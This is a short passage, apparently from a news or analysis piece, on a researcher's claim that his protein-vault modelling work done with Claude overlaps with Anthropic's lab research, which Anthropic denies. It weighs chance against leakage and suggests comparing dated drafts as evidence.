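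Mestre reported a second overlap. He had been using Claude to develop a program that models how similar proteins assemble into bacterial and viral vaults. Anthropic denies that his work influenced its analysis. Two overlaps are harder to attribute to chance than one, but Mestre studies the same kinds of systems that Anthropic's laboratory is searching for, so some overlap is likely even without a leak. Comparing dated copies of his drafts with the instructions Anthropic gave its agents would provide better evidence than either side's statements.
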